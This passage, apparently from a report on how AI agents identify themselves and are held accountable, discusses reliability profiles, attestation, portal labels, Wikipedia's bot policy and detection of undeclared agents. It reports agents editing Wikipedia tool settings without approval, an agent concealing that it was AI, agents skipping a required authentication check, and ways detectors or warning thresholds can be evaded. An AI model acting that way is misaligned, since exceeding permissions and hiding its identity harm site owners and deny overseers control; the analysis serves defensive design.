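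Test results become outdated when the agent changes. If the software company rewrites the agent's instructions the day after the test, the report no longer describes the agent in use, and the supplier has no way to tell.

### Reliability profiles

In September 2026, Hsu and colleagues proposed a format that ties each result to the exact agent and conditions it covers. An Agent Reliability Profile is a signed record about one deployment, which they define by its model and version, the software around the model, its tools, credentials and environment, and the person accountable for it. Each profile makes the claim that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. For a deployment D, they write the boundary as

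S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

- T is the level of autonomy, from T0, where the software only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that other software enforces.
- O is the setting the agent is meant for, including the task, the data, the customers and the jurisdiction.
- A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action the agent may and may not perform.
- C is the set of controls around the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps and logs.

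The proposal is for finance, but Hsu and colleagues think experts could adapt it to other fields. The clinic's agent would fail immediately, because a claim about actions fails if the agent's permissions go beyond A⁺. The clinic would presumably put changes of address in A⁻, but the employee's login permits them. A profile could therefore reveal an ability that an agent card leaves out.

The test of autonomy is also stricter than a company's own description. Suppose the clinic claims level T2, at which a person approves every material action. An assessor would check how long the employee takes to approve each order and how often she changes or rejects one. The assessor might also put a test order for 400 boxes in her queue to see whether she notices, and block it before it reaches the supplier. If she approves everything within a second, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings are.

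The evidence behind a profile can come from different people:

| Profile | How the evidence arises | Whom the supplier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, asserted | The operator compiles its documents and settings without running any tests | The operator |
| Level 2, validated | The operator tests the agent in its own environment and signs a reproducible record | The operator, though others can detect a false statement more easily |
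| Level 3, verified | An independent assessor runs the same tests | The assessor |
| Benchmarked (a separate mark) | An independent assessor runs the agent in a shared environment on hidden, changing tasks | The assessor and whoever maintains the environment |

Each of the boundary's four parts can have its own level, and the profile's overall level is the lowest of them. If an assessor has verified the agent's actions and controls, but the operator has only asserted its autonomy and setting, the overall level is 1. This prevents an operator from advertising one thorough check as covering everything. Benchmarking allows agents to be compared, but the test environment may differ from the one where they work.

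A profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it, such as a new model that could alter the tested behaviour, a riskier kind of action or the loss of an important control. This is an advantage over a test report alone. But someone still has to notice the change and withdraw the profile, and the supplier can't see when the software company replaces a model. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains between checks.

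Independently checking the agents of hundreds of clinics would be expensive. The proposal would let an assessor verify the software company's platform once, to establish that no agent on it can exceed certain limits. Each clinic's agent could then have a cheap Level 1 profile that relies on the platform's. The shared profile covers only containment, so the supplier would learn that no agent on the platform can change an address, but not how often the clinic's agent miscounts gloves. A single breach of the platform's limits would also void every profile that relies on them. The proposal is still a working draft, and its value will depend on whether banks and their examiners use it.

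### Proof of which program is running

Hardware attestation can connect a test report to the agent the supplier is dealing with. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the processor computes a digest of it and signs the digest with a key from the chip's manufacturer. If the tester has published the digest of the version it examined, the supplier's portal can compare the two. If they match, the test results apply to the program that placed the order.

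A digest contains no information about a program's quality. A program that orders 400 boxes instead of four still has a valid digest. The supplier therefore has to trust the tester as well as the chip's manufacturer.

Attestation detects a change to the program better than any test report, because a new version has a new digest and the comparison fails immediately. But it covers only what the processor measured. The clinic's agent relies on a model that another firm runs, and that firm could replace the model without changing the digest of the software company's program. Attestation also would not detect a prompt injection in a product listing, or a change to the agent's instructions if the software company loads them from a database after the program starts.

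Data centres already use a related technique, in which a service checks certain properties of a process before giving it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues find that this technique has a similar limit.

### Reputation records

The supplier might learn most from how the agent has handled real orders. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together so that nobody can quietly rewrite it). It provides for three registries of agents, covering identity, reputation and validation (the results of outside checks). *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at 20 projects that combine agents with blockchains and names PAN Network as one of the few that explicitly implement ERC-8004. Of the 13 Ethereum standards the paper identifies as directly concerning AI or agents, only two were final.

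An entry in such a registry proves that an account gave a particular rating at a particular time. The blockchain keeps the rating from disappearing, but it can't prove that the reviewer ever bought gloves. The supplier has to trust the reviewers, and the software company could open 200 accounts and praise itself.

An average rating also changes slowly when an agent gets worse, and users can't tell from the average that it is out of date. Suppose the agent has handled 900 orders and got 99% of them right when the software company switches to a cheaper model, which gets one order in five wrong. After 50 more orders, the average has dropped only to 98%. A registry could start a new record with each model, but an operator could then clear a bad record by presenting a small update as a new agent.

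An average can also hide the most serious mistakes. An agent might choose the right gloves 999 times and then send a year's supply of anaesthetic to a stranger. Hsu and colleagues therefore report results separately instead of combining them into one score. An agent that fails a critical safety requirement gets no profile, however well it does on average.

### Whether published capabilities help attackers and rivals

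Operators have a reason to resist disclosing this evidence. A thief who reads that an agent can place orders and that it misreads pages listing gloves by the case knows which agent to trick and how. Rivals could learn which tools the software company has connected to its agent and where that agent performs badly.

Staufer and colleagues considered the first danger when they published their index and decided that the benefits outweighed it. They had used only public information and done no security research of their own. That is a good defence of the index, but it doesn't apply to new test results, which attackers wouldn't already have.

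Secrecy has not reliably protected agents either. Eight of the agents in the index had known security incidents or reported security concerns. They include Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields, and Manus, which had information for just one of them. This is weak evidence because researchers probably look harder for flaws in famous products.

The objection that disclosure helps attackers is much stronger for some details than for others. Operators already publish lists of their agents' skills, which are close to advertising. An overall error rate would help a supplier decide whether to double-check large orders, but a thief would still have to find out what triggers the errors. Details of which tests an agent failed, or which gaps remain in its controls, could show an attacker how to exploit it.

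Operators can therefore publish the harmless parts and restrict the rest. A2A lets an agent offer a fuller card to logged-in callers, and *Agent Discovery in A2A* advises operators to require a login for any card with sensitive details. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed selective disclosure for A2A agents, but a newer draft has replaced it. A reliability profile is a short summary, so the detailed evidence can stay with the operator. Digests of the confidential files let an assessor check later that nobody has altered them.

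Protecting an operator from the counterparty itself is harder. If the supplier learned that the agent compares only the first three products on a page, it could put its most expensive gloves there. The clinic wants the supplier to know how often its agent gets quantities wrong, but not how the agent chooses between prices. An independent assessor helps even an honest operator here, because it can examine both and give the supplier only the error rate.

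## The case for shared systems that display their agents

Signed requests, grants and reliability profiles mostly pass between programs. A supplier's managers may find an agent's error rate useful, but the receptionist who sees a glove order under her colleague's name will never read it. The supplier's portal can check all these records and still list the order under an employee's name. On this view, any system that grants an agent an identity or a power should also show that agent to the people who work in it.

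The idea is older than today's agents. In *Social Translucence* (2000), Erickson and Kellogg described a door in the IBM building where they worked. It opened from a stairwell into a hallway, and anyone who pushed it quickly could hit a person on the other side. A sign asking people to open it slowly had little effect. Erickson and Kellogg argued that a glass window would work better, for three reasons. People notice a face more readily than they read a sign (visibility). Once they have seen someone, ordinary courtesy makes them slow down (awareness). Even a person with no courtesy would slow down, because the other person could see who was pushing the door (accountability). They thought that most software lacked these properties.

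When an agent introduces itself in a message, the message's author has chosen the words, and they stay the same whatever happens next. A label that the portal generates can better reflect what the agent is actually doing.

Erickson and Kellogg were writing about people, but an agent may not behave any better because somebody is watching. Accountability therefore has to work through the clinic and the software company, which would know that their names appear beside everything the agent does.

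### Labels drawn from the system's own records

The supplier's portal needs three sets of records to run, and together they contain most of what a label should show. The account register lists each account's owner. The login system records how each visitor logged in, such as with a password, a key or a token that names both the agent and the person it acts for. The permission table lists what each account may do, and the portal checks it before carrying out a request.

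When a clerk opens an order, the portal can look up all three and compose the label. Neither the agent nor its operator writes any of it. If the clinic lowers the agent's limit from $500 to $200, the page shows $200 the next time someone loads it. With an agent card, somebody at the software company would have to remember to edit a file.

Suppose the clinic's agent has its own account, with a grant that lasts until Friday. The portal could show the following:

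| Display | What staff would see | What other software could read |
|---|---|---|
| Label beside each order and message | "Reordering agent, acting for the dental clinic" | The account type, the agent's identifier and the clinic's identifier |
| Permission summary, one click away | "Can order supplies up to $500 for delivery to the address on file, until Friday. Cannot change the address." | The permitted actions, with the limit and expiry time as separate fields |
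| Activity log | "Wednesday 14:05: ordered gloves, $110. Wednesday 14:20: tried to change the address, refused." | The same events, each with its time, result and the grant that covered it |

The receptionist would now see that an agent had placed the glove order, and would not need to ask a colleague who knows nothing about it. The clinic's stocktaking agent could read the same entry and leave gloves off its list.

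The summary has to come from the rules that the portal enforces, because a description that someone typed when creating the account could be wrong. In the PocketOS accident, the startup had created a token for managing web domains, and a label based on that purpose would have been falsely reassuring. A summary based on what the hosting provider's system allowed would have listed deleting storage volumes. The founder might not have read it, but he would have had a chance to learn that the token allowed deletion before the agent found out.

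A shared system should not show everyone everything about its agents. Erickson and Kellogg chose the word "translucent" over "transparent" because people also need privacy. They gave the example of an election, where votes should be secret but the people who count them should be accountable to everyone. On the portal, the clinic's staff could see the whole log, and the supplier's clerk could see the label and the permissions relevant to an order. Another clinic using the portal has no reason to see any of this unless the two clinics share an order.

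The log also has to make sense to someone who wasn't there. *The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) is named after the knotted cords on which the Incas kept records. Many cords survive, but the practice of reading them does not. Tallam argues that the same can happen to the records of AI systems. An organisation may keep every prompt, tool call and approval and still be unable to tell which of them belonged to the same action. To avoid this, a later reader should be able to find out who asked for the action, under what authority, what information was in scope, which software ran and what resulted, without relying on anyone's memory.

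The paper is a conceptual argument without measurements, but the problem is easy to recognise. Suppose that in nine months the clinic disputes an order for 400 boxes. A list of 3,000 time-stamped requests would satisfy a rule about keeping logs, but a single entry linking the order to the grant, the agent and its software version would settle the dispute much faster. The portal can't write the whole entry because it has no record of which model the software company was using that day.

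### What the records don't contain

The design cannot work with the clinic's current setup. Because the agent uses the employee's login, all three sets of records describe her. The portal's label would match those records, so it would show a human being instead of the agent.

Labels make unlabelled agents harder to notice, because once most agents have a label, people will start to take a missing label as a sign that they are dealing with a person. Before the portal introduced labels, a careful clerk might have wondered whether any odd order came from an agent.

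The portal also has no record of the agent's capabilities, such as its tendency to misread pages that list gloves by the case, or what it can do elsewhere. A label could at most link to an outside assessor's report.

The records also do not show what an agent is about to do, but its behaviour sometimes can. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, simulated pairs of agents that had to collect six items of food from a grid, in an order that only the leader knew. The follower had to infer the next item from the leader's movements. The leader either took the most efficient path or chose movements that set its target apart from the alternatives, for example by keeping away from other items. Over seven grid sizes, with 250 simulations of each condition on each grid, the teams with the clearer leader did as well or better. These were simple agents that shared a goal, and a seller's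 agent and a buyer's agent would have less reason to make their intentions obvious.

### Wikipedia's bot rules

Wikipedia has the most developed version of this design in everyday use, since automated programs have long edited it alongside people. Wikipedia's bot policy covers the English edition. It deals with most of the features that a counterparty might care about:

| Feature | What the policy requires | Where other editors find it |
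|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate account, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name | Beside each edit |
| Responsible person | An operator, who must repair any damage | The bot's user page |
| Principal, if someone else directs the bot | The name of the editor who asked for the change | Typically the edit summary |
| Capability | A precise description of the task and, in most cases, a supervised trial | The archived request for approval |
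| Access route | Edits only while logged in to the bot's own account | The account name on the edit |
| Power | A "bot" flag, with separate scrutiny for administrator rights | The account's user group |

An operator who wants to run a bot, for example to rename categories, first files a public request. Any editor can ask questions, including members of the Bot Approvals Group, a volunteer committee. The committee typically allows a short trial, during which the operator checks the edits and repairs mistakes. If the trial goes well, the committee approves that task and a senior user adds the flag. A completely new task usually needs a new request. A bot should not make more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval.

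The rule about other people's requests is the closest match to the clinic's situation. If an editor tells a bot to make a change, the bot must verify who the editor is in a way that is hard to fake, and the editor's name must be public. The preferred method under the policy is for the bot to use OAuth to make the change from the editor's own account. The edit then carries the responsible person's name, but it may conceal that software made the change. The policy allows this for programs that act on a person's specific instruction. Concealing the software's role would be a greater loss with an agent that decides for itself what to change.

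Wikipedia also lets only administrators run bots with administrator rights, and the operator must show the bot's code to the committee on request. The clinic has no such check, because nobody at the supplier considered whether the employee's permissions were suitable for software.

All this works well for a narrow, repetitive task that an operator can describe in advance, but not for a general agent. The policy discourages unsupervised changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, because nobody can rule out mistakes. An agent that writes or rewrites whatever its user asks for has no fixed task to approve, and Wikipedia has restricted that kind of use. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) reports that the new rule still allows some use of AI in copy-editing and translation. In June, co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP that AI agents might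 usefully alert editors to niche news, but "we would not let it edit directly", according to The Straits Times' *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026).

An agent can still open an ordinary Wikipedia account. The Wikipedian's blog post *TomWikiAssist* describes one that did so under that name in March 2026 and created several articles. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the style and flagged it. Only after that did the agent state on its user page that an AI agent operated the account. It later volunteered the full name of its alleged operator. Editors could not tell whether the name was right, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities. If the agent had been an approved bot, its operator would have been on record before its first edit.

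The old rules rely partly on speed to identify bots. A conventional bot is recognizable because it makes hundreds of quick edits, but an agent built on a language model can edit at a human pace. Some Wikipedia editors argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered such agents, while others replied that a slow agent would not look bot-like.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes edits that the foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, believes came from OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests in sandbox areas that ordinary readers don't see, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. Nobody had asked for approval. The bot policy allows a small number of unapproved tests in sandboxes, so the changes to the citation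 tool are the clearer breach.

The agents also made millions of requests for data, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. Wikipedia's approval rule would not have covered most of this, because it applies to logged actions such as edits and uploads. Reading a page doesn't appear in its public history, so a display of accounts and edits would not have shown the heaviest use. A site must be able to recognise agents before it can display them, and Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) quotes Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, as asking that AI companies' systems at least be easy for site owners to identify.

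### Drones and market orders

Two other fields have made machines identify themselves, and they differ in who receives the signal. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifier by radio, along with their position, speed and altitude. Drones with the function built in also broadcast the position of the control station, which is usually where the pilot is. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the broadcast. The identifier means little to a bystander, because only the agency and the police can see the owner's name. But a bystander can use the control station's position to find the pilot and ask them to stop. The nearest equivalent on the supplier's portal would be a button for contacting a person at the clinic or the software company.

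European financial markets tag orders mainly for supervisors. Under a 2014 directive, known as MiFID II, trading venues must be able to identify which orders an algorithm generated, which algorithm it was and who initiated them. Supervisors can ask for this information. The trader on the other side of the deal ordinarily doesn't see the tag, so it helps reconstruct events after a disturbance but doesn't help anyone decide whether to trade. That may suit a market where traders compete anonymously on price, but it would be little use to a clerk reviewing a change of address.

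### Do people read the signals correctly?

A label can reach the right person in time and still mislead her. Robotics researchers have studied this problem because people in a warehouse or museum have to guess what a moving machine will do. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel et al., 2026) distinguishes legibility, or how accurately observers interpret a message, from intuitiveness, or how easily they understand it without instruction.

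Researchers gave a wheeled robot two ways of communicating. In one, it used only a strip of coloured lights. In the other, a small humanoid robot mounted on top spoke, pointed and turned its head. Each method conveyed five messages: that the robot was working normally, wanted attention, was about to turn, had an error, or had met an obstacle. Participants chose the meaning from a list and rated how hard it was to understand. The researchers analysed answers from 97 people who watched videos online. They also recruited 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich, who watched the robot in person while an experimenter controlled it.

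| Message | Correct with speech and gesture | Correct with lights only |
|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | 85% | 39% |
| About to turn | 77% | 33% |
| Error | 91% | 77% |

The lights conveyed errors reasonably well, probably because people already associate red with trouble. They conveyed the turn badly. The researchers had signalled it with a sweeping yellow light modelled on a car's indicator, which most people didn't recognise away from the road. Schreiter and colleagues recommend simple lights for a robot's status and richer signals for its intentions.

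The results for the obstacle message depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. With red lights, 77% of people chose "error", the expected answer. When the humanoid robot pointed at the obstacle and asked people to clear it, 54% chose "error", and when it gestured without speaking, 28% did. Some people took the gestures as a request for attention, which was arguably right, since the robot was asking for help and the list had no option for a blocked path.

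On average, 65% of answers were correct online and 35% in the museum. Ratings of ease fell much less, from 3.33 to 2.95 out of 5. The scales are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that people can find a signal nearly as easy while getting it wrong much more often. Some of the drop may come from the set-up, because online viewers could replay a video and museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30.

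These results come from robots, and an on-screen label may be easier to read than a flashing light, but they are still useful for designing a test. The supplier could show some clerks a sample order with a robot-shaped icon and others the same order with the sentence "An agent placed this order for the clinic". Asking whether the label was clear would measure only intuitiveness. To measure legibility, the supplier should ask a question with a definite answer, such as whether this agent could change the delivery address, and compare the replies with the permission table. It should run the test in an office on a busy morning as well as online.

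A label may also change how people treat the agent, which is a separate matter from whether they understand it.

### When the law requires a notice

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

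If the clinic's agent starts a chat with the supplier's clerk, the rule plainly covers it. If the agent only fills in an order form that the clerk reads later, it is less clear that the two have interacted directly. The duty also falls on the system's provider, not the portal, so the portal doesn't have to add a label. The notice doesn't have to name the clinic or describe the agent's powers. A single notice in the first chat would meet the deadline, but it may not help the clerk when she looks at a list of orders three weeks later.

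California's law is narrower. Since July 2019 it has prohibited misleading people about whether they are dealing with a bot in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Clearly disclosing the bot protects the person using it from liability. Using an undeclared agent to order gloves honestly would probably not break the law, because it requires an intent to deceive.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists ten principles for managing their risks. One is legibility, which the report defines more broadly than the robot study does. Both an agent's users and the outsiders it affects must be able to understand its plans, choice of tools and intermediate steps. The report separates this from auditability, which concerns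 only whether someone can reconstruct what the agent did, so the clinic's list of 3,000 requests could be auditable without being legible.

The report asks organisations that deploy agents to decide which consequential decisions to flag to users as they happen. It cites a group of Chinese developers who have committed to doing this for critical operations, on the grounds that users can't reasonably follow every step. The principle is not law, and the report acknowledges that some practices are more mature than others.

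Bengio and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the system's records to the agent's own account. They cite research by Anthropic which suggests that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. An agent might say that it chose a new address because the clinic had moved. The clerk could rely on the portal's log, though it would show only that the agent requested the change at 14:20 and which permission it used.

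### Labels that nobody notices

One objection is that people stop noticing a label that is always there. Web browsers, for example, displayed a padlock for years beside the address of any site with a secure connection. Google's research in 2021 found that only 11% of participants correctly understood what it meant, and the company replaced the icon in Chrome in 2023. The padlock was based on a certificate that the browser had checked, so accurate records alone did not make the signal useful.

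Requests for approval have a similar problem, the consent exhaustion that Galluzzo warned about. According to Bengio and colleagues, both Anthropic and Perplexity have told the US government that consent exhaustion is a core weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries. But Anthropic found in its own measurements that experienced users of its agents approved more actions automatically and also interrupted the agents more often. These users seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble.

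Suppose agents place 40 orders a day on the supplier's portal and ask to change a delivery address about once a month. If the portal showed the same warning for every agent request, a clerk would dismiss about 800 warnings in 20 working days before reaching the one for the address change. The portal could instead put a small, constant label on the orders and interrupt the clerk only for the address change. The glass window has the same advantage over the sign, because the view through it changes when someone is there.

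Wikipedia's bot flag hides a bot's edits from the default list of recent changes so that volunteers can concentrate on edits by people. Anyone who wants to see the bots' edits can switch them back on. Because a malfunctioning bot attracts less attention when its edits are hidden, Wikipedia's policy asks operators to run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for people to review the edits.

The supplier would have to decide what triggers a warning, and a hijacked agent could stay just below that threshold. An order for 400 boxes of gloves would trigger a warning, but ten orders for 40 boxes on separate days might not. The portal could catch this by comparing each order with the clinic's running total for the month, which it can compute from the same activity log.

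## Whether a false or missing identity can be detected

The supplier's portal can add up an agent's orders only if its records attribute them to the agent. If the agent logs in as an employee, the running total mixes her orders with the agent's. All five positions on what agents should show assume that someone notices such cases often enough that lying or staying silent about what they are isn't worth the risk for agents.

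A false identity is easier to detect than a missing one. If a stranger claims the software company's domain, the portal can test the signature, and the defences against altered, invented and copied IDs apply. An agent that claims no identity gives the portal nothing to test and looks like a person with a browser until somebody suspects otherwise.

Who can act on that suspicion depends on how much authority the participants share. Reid and colleagues sort systems into three levels by the least governance that any two of their agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept the same rules, which they negotiate or a platform sets. In open environments, no authority covers everyone.

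| Level | Who can check an agent's identity | What they can do about a failure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The organisation, for every agent | Withdraw its credentials, stop it and undo its work where possible | Agents missing from the records, and copies that share a key |
| Federated | Each member for its own agents, and the shared system for what passes between members | Suspend a member's agents or start a dispute | Which issuers to trust, and whether members' records and terms match |
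| Open | Each participant, from whatever the visitor reveals | Refuse any visitor, slow it down or limit what it can do | Agents with no issuer, cheap new identities and signals that people can't read |

### One organisation governs every agent

An organisation that built or bought all its agents can give each running copy an identifier and a named owner, and its systems can refuse anything without them. Reid and colleagues describe three ways the organisation may still be unable to tell whom an agent was acting for: several agents may share one account, one agent may serve many people without recording whose task it was doing, or the register may list the agent but no owner. Existing standards can close all three gaps.

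Many organisations leave these gaps open, as the survey figures on shared keys and borrowed logins suggest. Finding a stray agent may also mean searching a long list. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities (accounts and keys that belong to software) in companies, which found 144 of them for every human identity. That ratio gives an idea of how long the list could be, though it doesn't measure how many agents are hidden.

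Copies are harder to detect, because anyone who can copy an agent's files, including its key, can start a second agent that passes every check the first one passes. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that only one copy is running unless the identity is tied to hardware.

Stopping an agent may not stop the sub-agents it started. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down to every sub-agent, and that each agent have a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive.

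An organisation can also be wrong about which level it is on. Suppose the supplier carefully governs the help-desk agent it runs, and a customer then sends her own agent to the help desk. The system now contains an agent that the supplier neither chose nor registered. The supplier's internal checks would all pass, since none of them covers the customer's agent.

### Several organisations share rules

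Suppose the supplier, its clinics and their software companies sign one agreement about agents on the portal. The supplier's log shows an order for 400 boxes, but the software company's log shows that its agent ordered four. Each company can inspect only its own records, and the two logs may use different names for the agent.

Reid and colleagues propose a shared register that links every agent to a principal, and a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each member would also sign the record of what its own agents did. This commits the member to one version, so an arbitrator could compare what each company signed at the time rather than rely on what each now says. The members' agreement can also set penalties in advance, such as suspending a member's agents, and allow a period in which a large order can still be cancelled.

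When one company's agent deals directly with another's, the agents may have to check each other. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, tested whether language models can do this. They set up two domains, like two small companies, with two agents in each. Every agent controlled its own identifier, whose public key was on a shared ledger, and held signed credentials from an issuer in its domain. Ordinary software did the cryptography, while OpenAI models, following written instructions, decided what to send, when to check it and what to do next.

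The researchers ran the procedure 100 times per model inside each domain and ten times per model between the domains, which makes at least 840 runs across the four models they name. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and both agents agreed that a check in one direction was enough to issue a credential, although their instructions required checks in both directions.

The experiment recorded one lapse in 840 runs, with nobody trying to cause one. Even at that rate, an impostor who could keep trying would have a better than even chance of success after about 600 attempts, if the attempts were independent. An impostor who also argued for skipping the check might need far fewer.

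The agents' much more common error was failing to complete a check between two genuine parties. Models sometimes dropped a required field from a credential or misspelled an attribute as they passed it along, so the signature no longer matched. Others forgot data they had already received, or waited indefinitely for more. GPT-4.1 nearly always succeeded within one domain and across the two, but often failed within the other, although the instructions were largely the same. This was partly because of how the software in that domain gave the model its tools.

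These models are old, and newer ones would probably garble fewer credentials. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues draw a more lasting lesson, that ordinary software should carry the credentials and the model should decide which ones to share. The supplier's portal could work the same way, using a program that always checks the signature before it reads the order. An impostor could not persuade that program to skip the check.

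Members can misread the result of even a correct check if they use words differently. A field marked "authorised" might mean that the clinic's manager approved the order, or only that the login succeeded. Reid and colleagues therefore want the agreement to define such terms. They also warn that large vendors may adopt incompatible identity standards, and that no institution has clearly taken on the work of connecting them.

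The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which promotes a standard identifier for companies, suggests a credential that links an agent to a verified person in a verified organisation, according to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*. The credential would connect companies through an identity they already have. It would give the supplier strong evidence, but only about agents that present it.

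### Nobody governs the whole

A shop that sells to anyone can't rely on a shared agreement. Reid and colleagues write that disclosure in such a setting "is not enforceable". The shop could build separate entrances for people and agents, but an undeclared agent can use the one for people. CAPTCHAs slow human visitors, and capable agents increasingly solve them.

Identity schemes also cover only those who join, which may leave out agents that people run at home. Even an agent that joins can use many names. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers found more than 1.5 million agents but could establish only about 17,000 human principals, or one for every 88 agents. Some of those people may have run many agents openly, so the ratio doesn't prove fraud, but it does show that the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people behind them.

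Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every counterparty in such places as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems, and to limit what any visitor can do. The supplier could do this by asking for a phone call before any change of address, whoever requests it. That protects the parcel, but the clerk still wouldn't know whether an agent had made the request.

Nobody knows how much web traffic comes from undeclared agents, because a count can include only those that someone recognised. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites Cloudflare's estimate that AI bots accounted for 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025, but the true share could be higher.

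Researchers have better evidence on particular products. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used canary tokens, unique strings planted in web pages. If a chatbot later repeats a string, the researchers can look up which visitor collected it. Some chatbots relied on visitors with declared names, such as Microsoft's Copilot on Bingbot and Google's Gemini on Googlebot. A chatbot called Solar relied on visitors that called themselves Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge. A site that blocked every published AI crawler name would still have let those visitors in.

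The method is unusually good at identifying whose visitor it was, because the product's answers reveal it. But it works only when the product answers questions after the visit. An agent that only orders gloves, for example, repeats nothing the supplier could look for.

### Telling agents from people

A site can also look for contradictions in a visitor's requests. Browsers add lines to each request that describe what triggered it, such as whether the visitor opened a page or the page loaded data in the background. *Whose Agent Are You?* compared these lines for six web agents. BrowserUse sent combinations that a person's browser wouldn't produce. All six agents also varied the order of the lines, which a real browser keeps fixed. The paper attributes this to the agents adapting their requests to the task, but the automation software around the model seems at least as likely a cause. If so,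 a developer could remove the clue in an update.

Behaviour may be harder to disguise. Wang and colleagues built a test website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and reading and answering a forum post. Each visitor received a private version of the site at a random address, so the researchers always knew who was visiting. They ran seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and Claude for Chrome, 1,000 times each, and recruited 56 students, whose visits produced 546 recordings.

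A script on the page recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser and 50 features of how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the recordings to sort visitors into eight groups, one for people and one for each agent, and tested it on the rest.

The browser features helped little when several agents used the same browser, but the agents' behaviour was distinctive. Some pasted text where a person would type it, some repeatedly deleted and retyped it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The program detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one.

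That comparison favours the new program, which had trained on the same agents doing the same tasks on the same site. Cloudflare's program has to work on millions of sites without locking out the sites' customers. The new program also has only eight groups, so it has to put an agent it has never seen into one of them, possibly "people".

Detecting all seven agents also doesn't show how many people the program would wrongly flag. A fifth of the 546 human recordings is about 109, and even if the program had classified all of those correctly, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.7%, at the usual 95% confidence. The uncertainty is wider still because each student supplied several recordings. Students at one university may also behave differently from a clinic manager who lets a password manager fill in the form, or a blind customer who never uses a mouse.

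Small error rates matter because most visitors are people. If p is the share of visits by undeclared agents, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of people it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged visits that are people = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

Suppose the supplier's portal gets 10,000 visits a day, 200 of them by undeclared agents. A detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would flag 190 agents and 98 people, so about a third of the flagged visitors would be human. If it wrongly flagged 3% of people, 61% of the flagged visitors would be human. The supplier could use such a detector to decide whom to ask for confirmation, but it would be a bad basis for closing accounts.

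The detector also has a drawback that the other signals don't have. To find the 200 agents, the portal has to record how all its customers type and move the mouse.

At best, the portal can detect that the visitor behaves like Comet, but it can't identify who sent Comet. Wang and colleagues also expect that agents may come to behave more like people.

### Finding out whose agent it was

In 2026, some organisations had to work out whose agent had caused damage after it had already happened. The Spanish Data Protection Agency announced its first notification of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. The agent could change personal data and open invoices. Biometric Update reports that it used "a known language model", but this barely narrows the search because many operators may run agents on the same model. Similarly, the Wikimedia Foundation could say only that it believed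 the agents on its sites were OpenAI's.

The signals that agents might carry differ greatly in whether they would be present in such a case:

| Signal | Whether it would be there when nobody had authorised the access | What the victim could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A signature that the agent's own software adds | Only if the agent kept using its normal tools | The operator's domain |
| A signature that the operator's network adds to everything leaving it | Yes, if the agent's traffic went that way | The operator's domain |
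| A signed grant from a principal | No, because no principal granted anything | That the agent had no proof of authority |
| A label drawn from the site's accounts | Yes, but for the account the agent used | Possibly the name of an innocent employee |
| Typing and mouse movements | Only if the agent used a page that records them | That software was involved, and perhaps which product |
| The operator's own logs | Yes, if the operator keeps them | Which agent it was, once the operator looks and reports it |

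Grants and delegation chains would help a site refuse an intruder but not find the intruder's operator. An agent card wouldn't help either, since it describes an agent offering its services.

A signature added by the operator's network would shorten the delay most when the operator is honest and its agent has gone wrong. The agent couldn't leave the signature off, either by mistake or to finish its task, and the victim could find the operator's domain in its own records on the first day. The signature wouldn't help against a criminal operator, who controls the network and would switch signing off. It would also fail if the agent went around the network, for example by working through someone else's machine.

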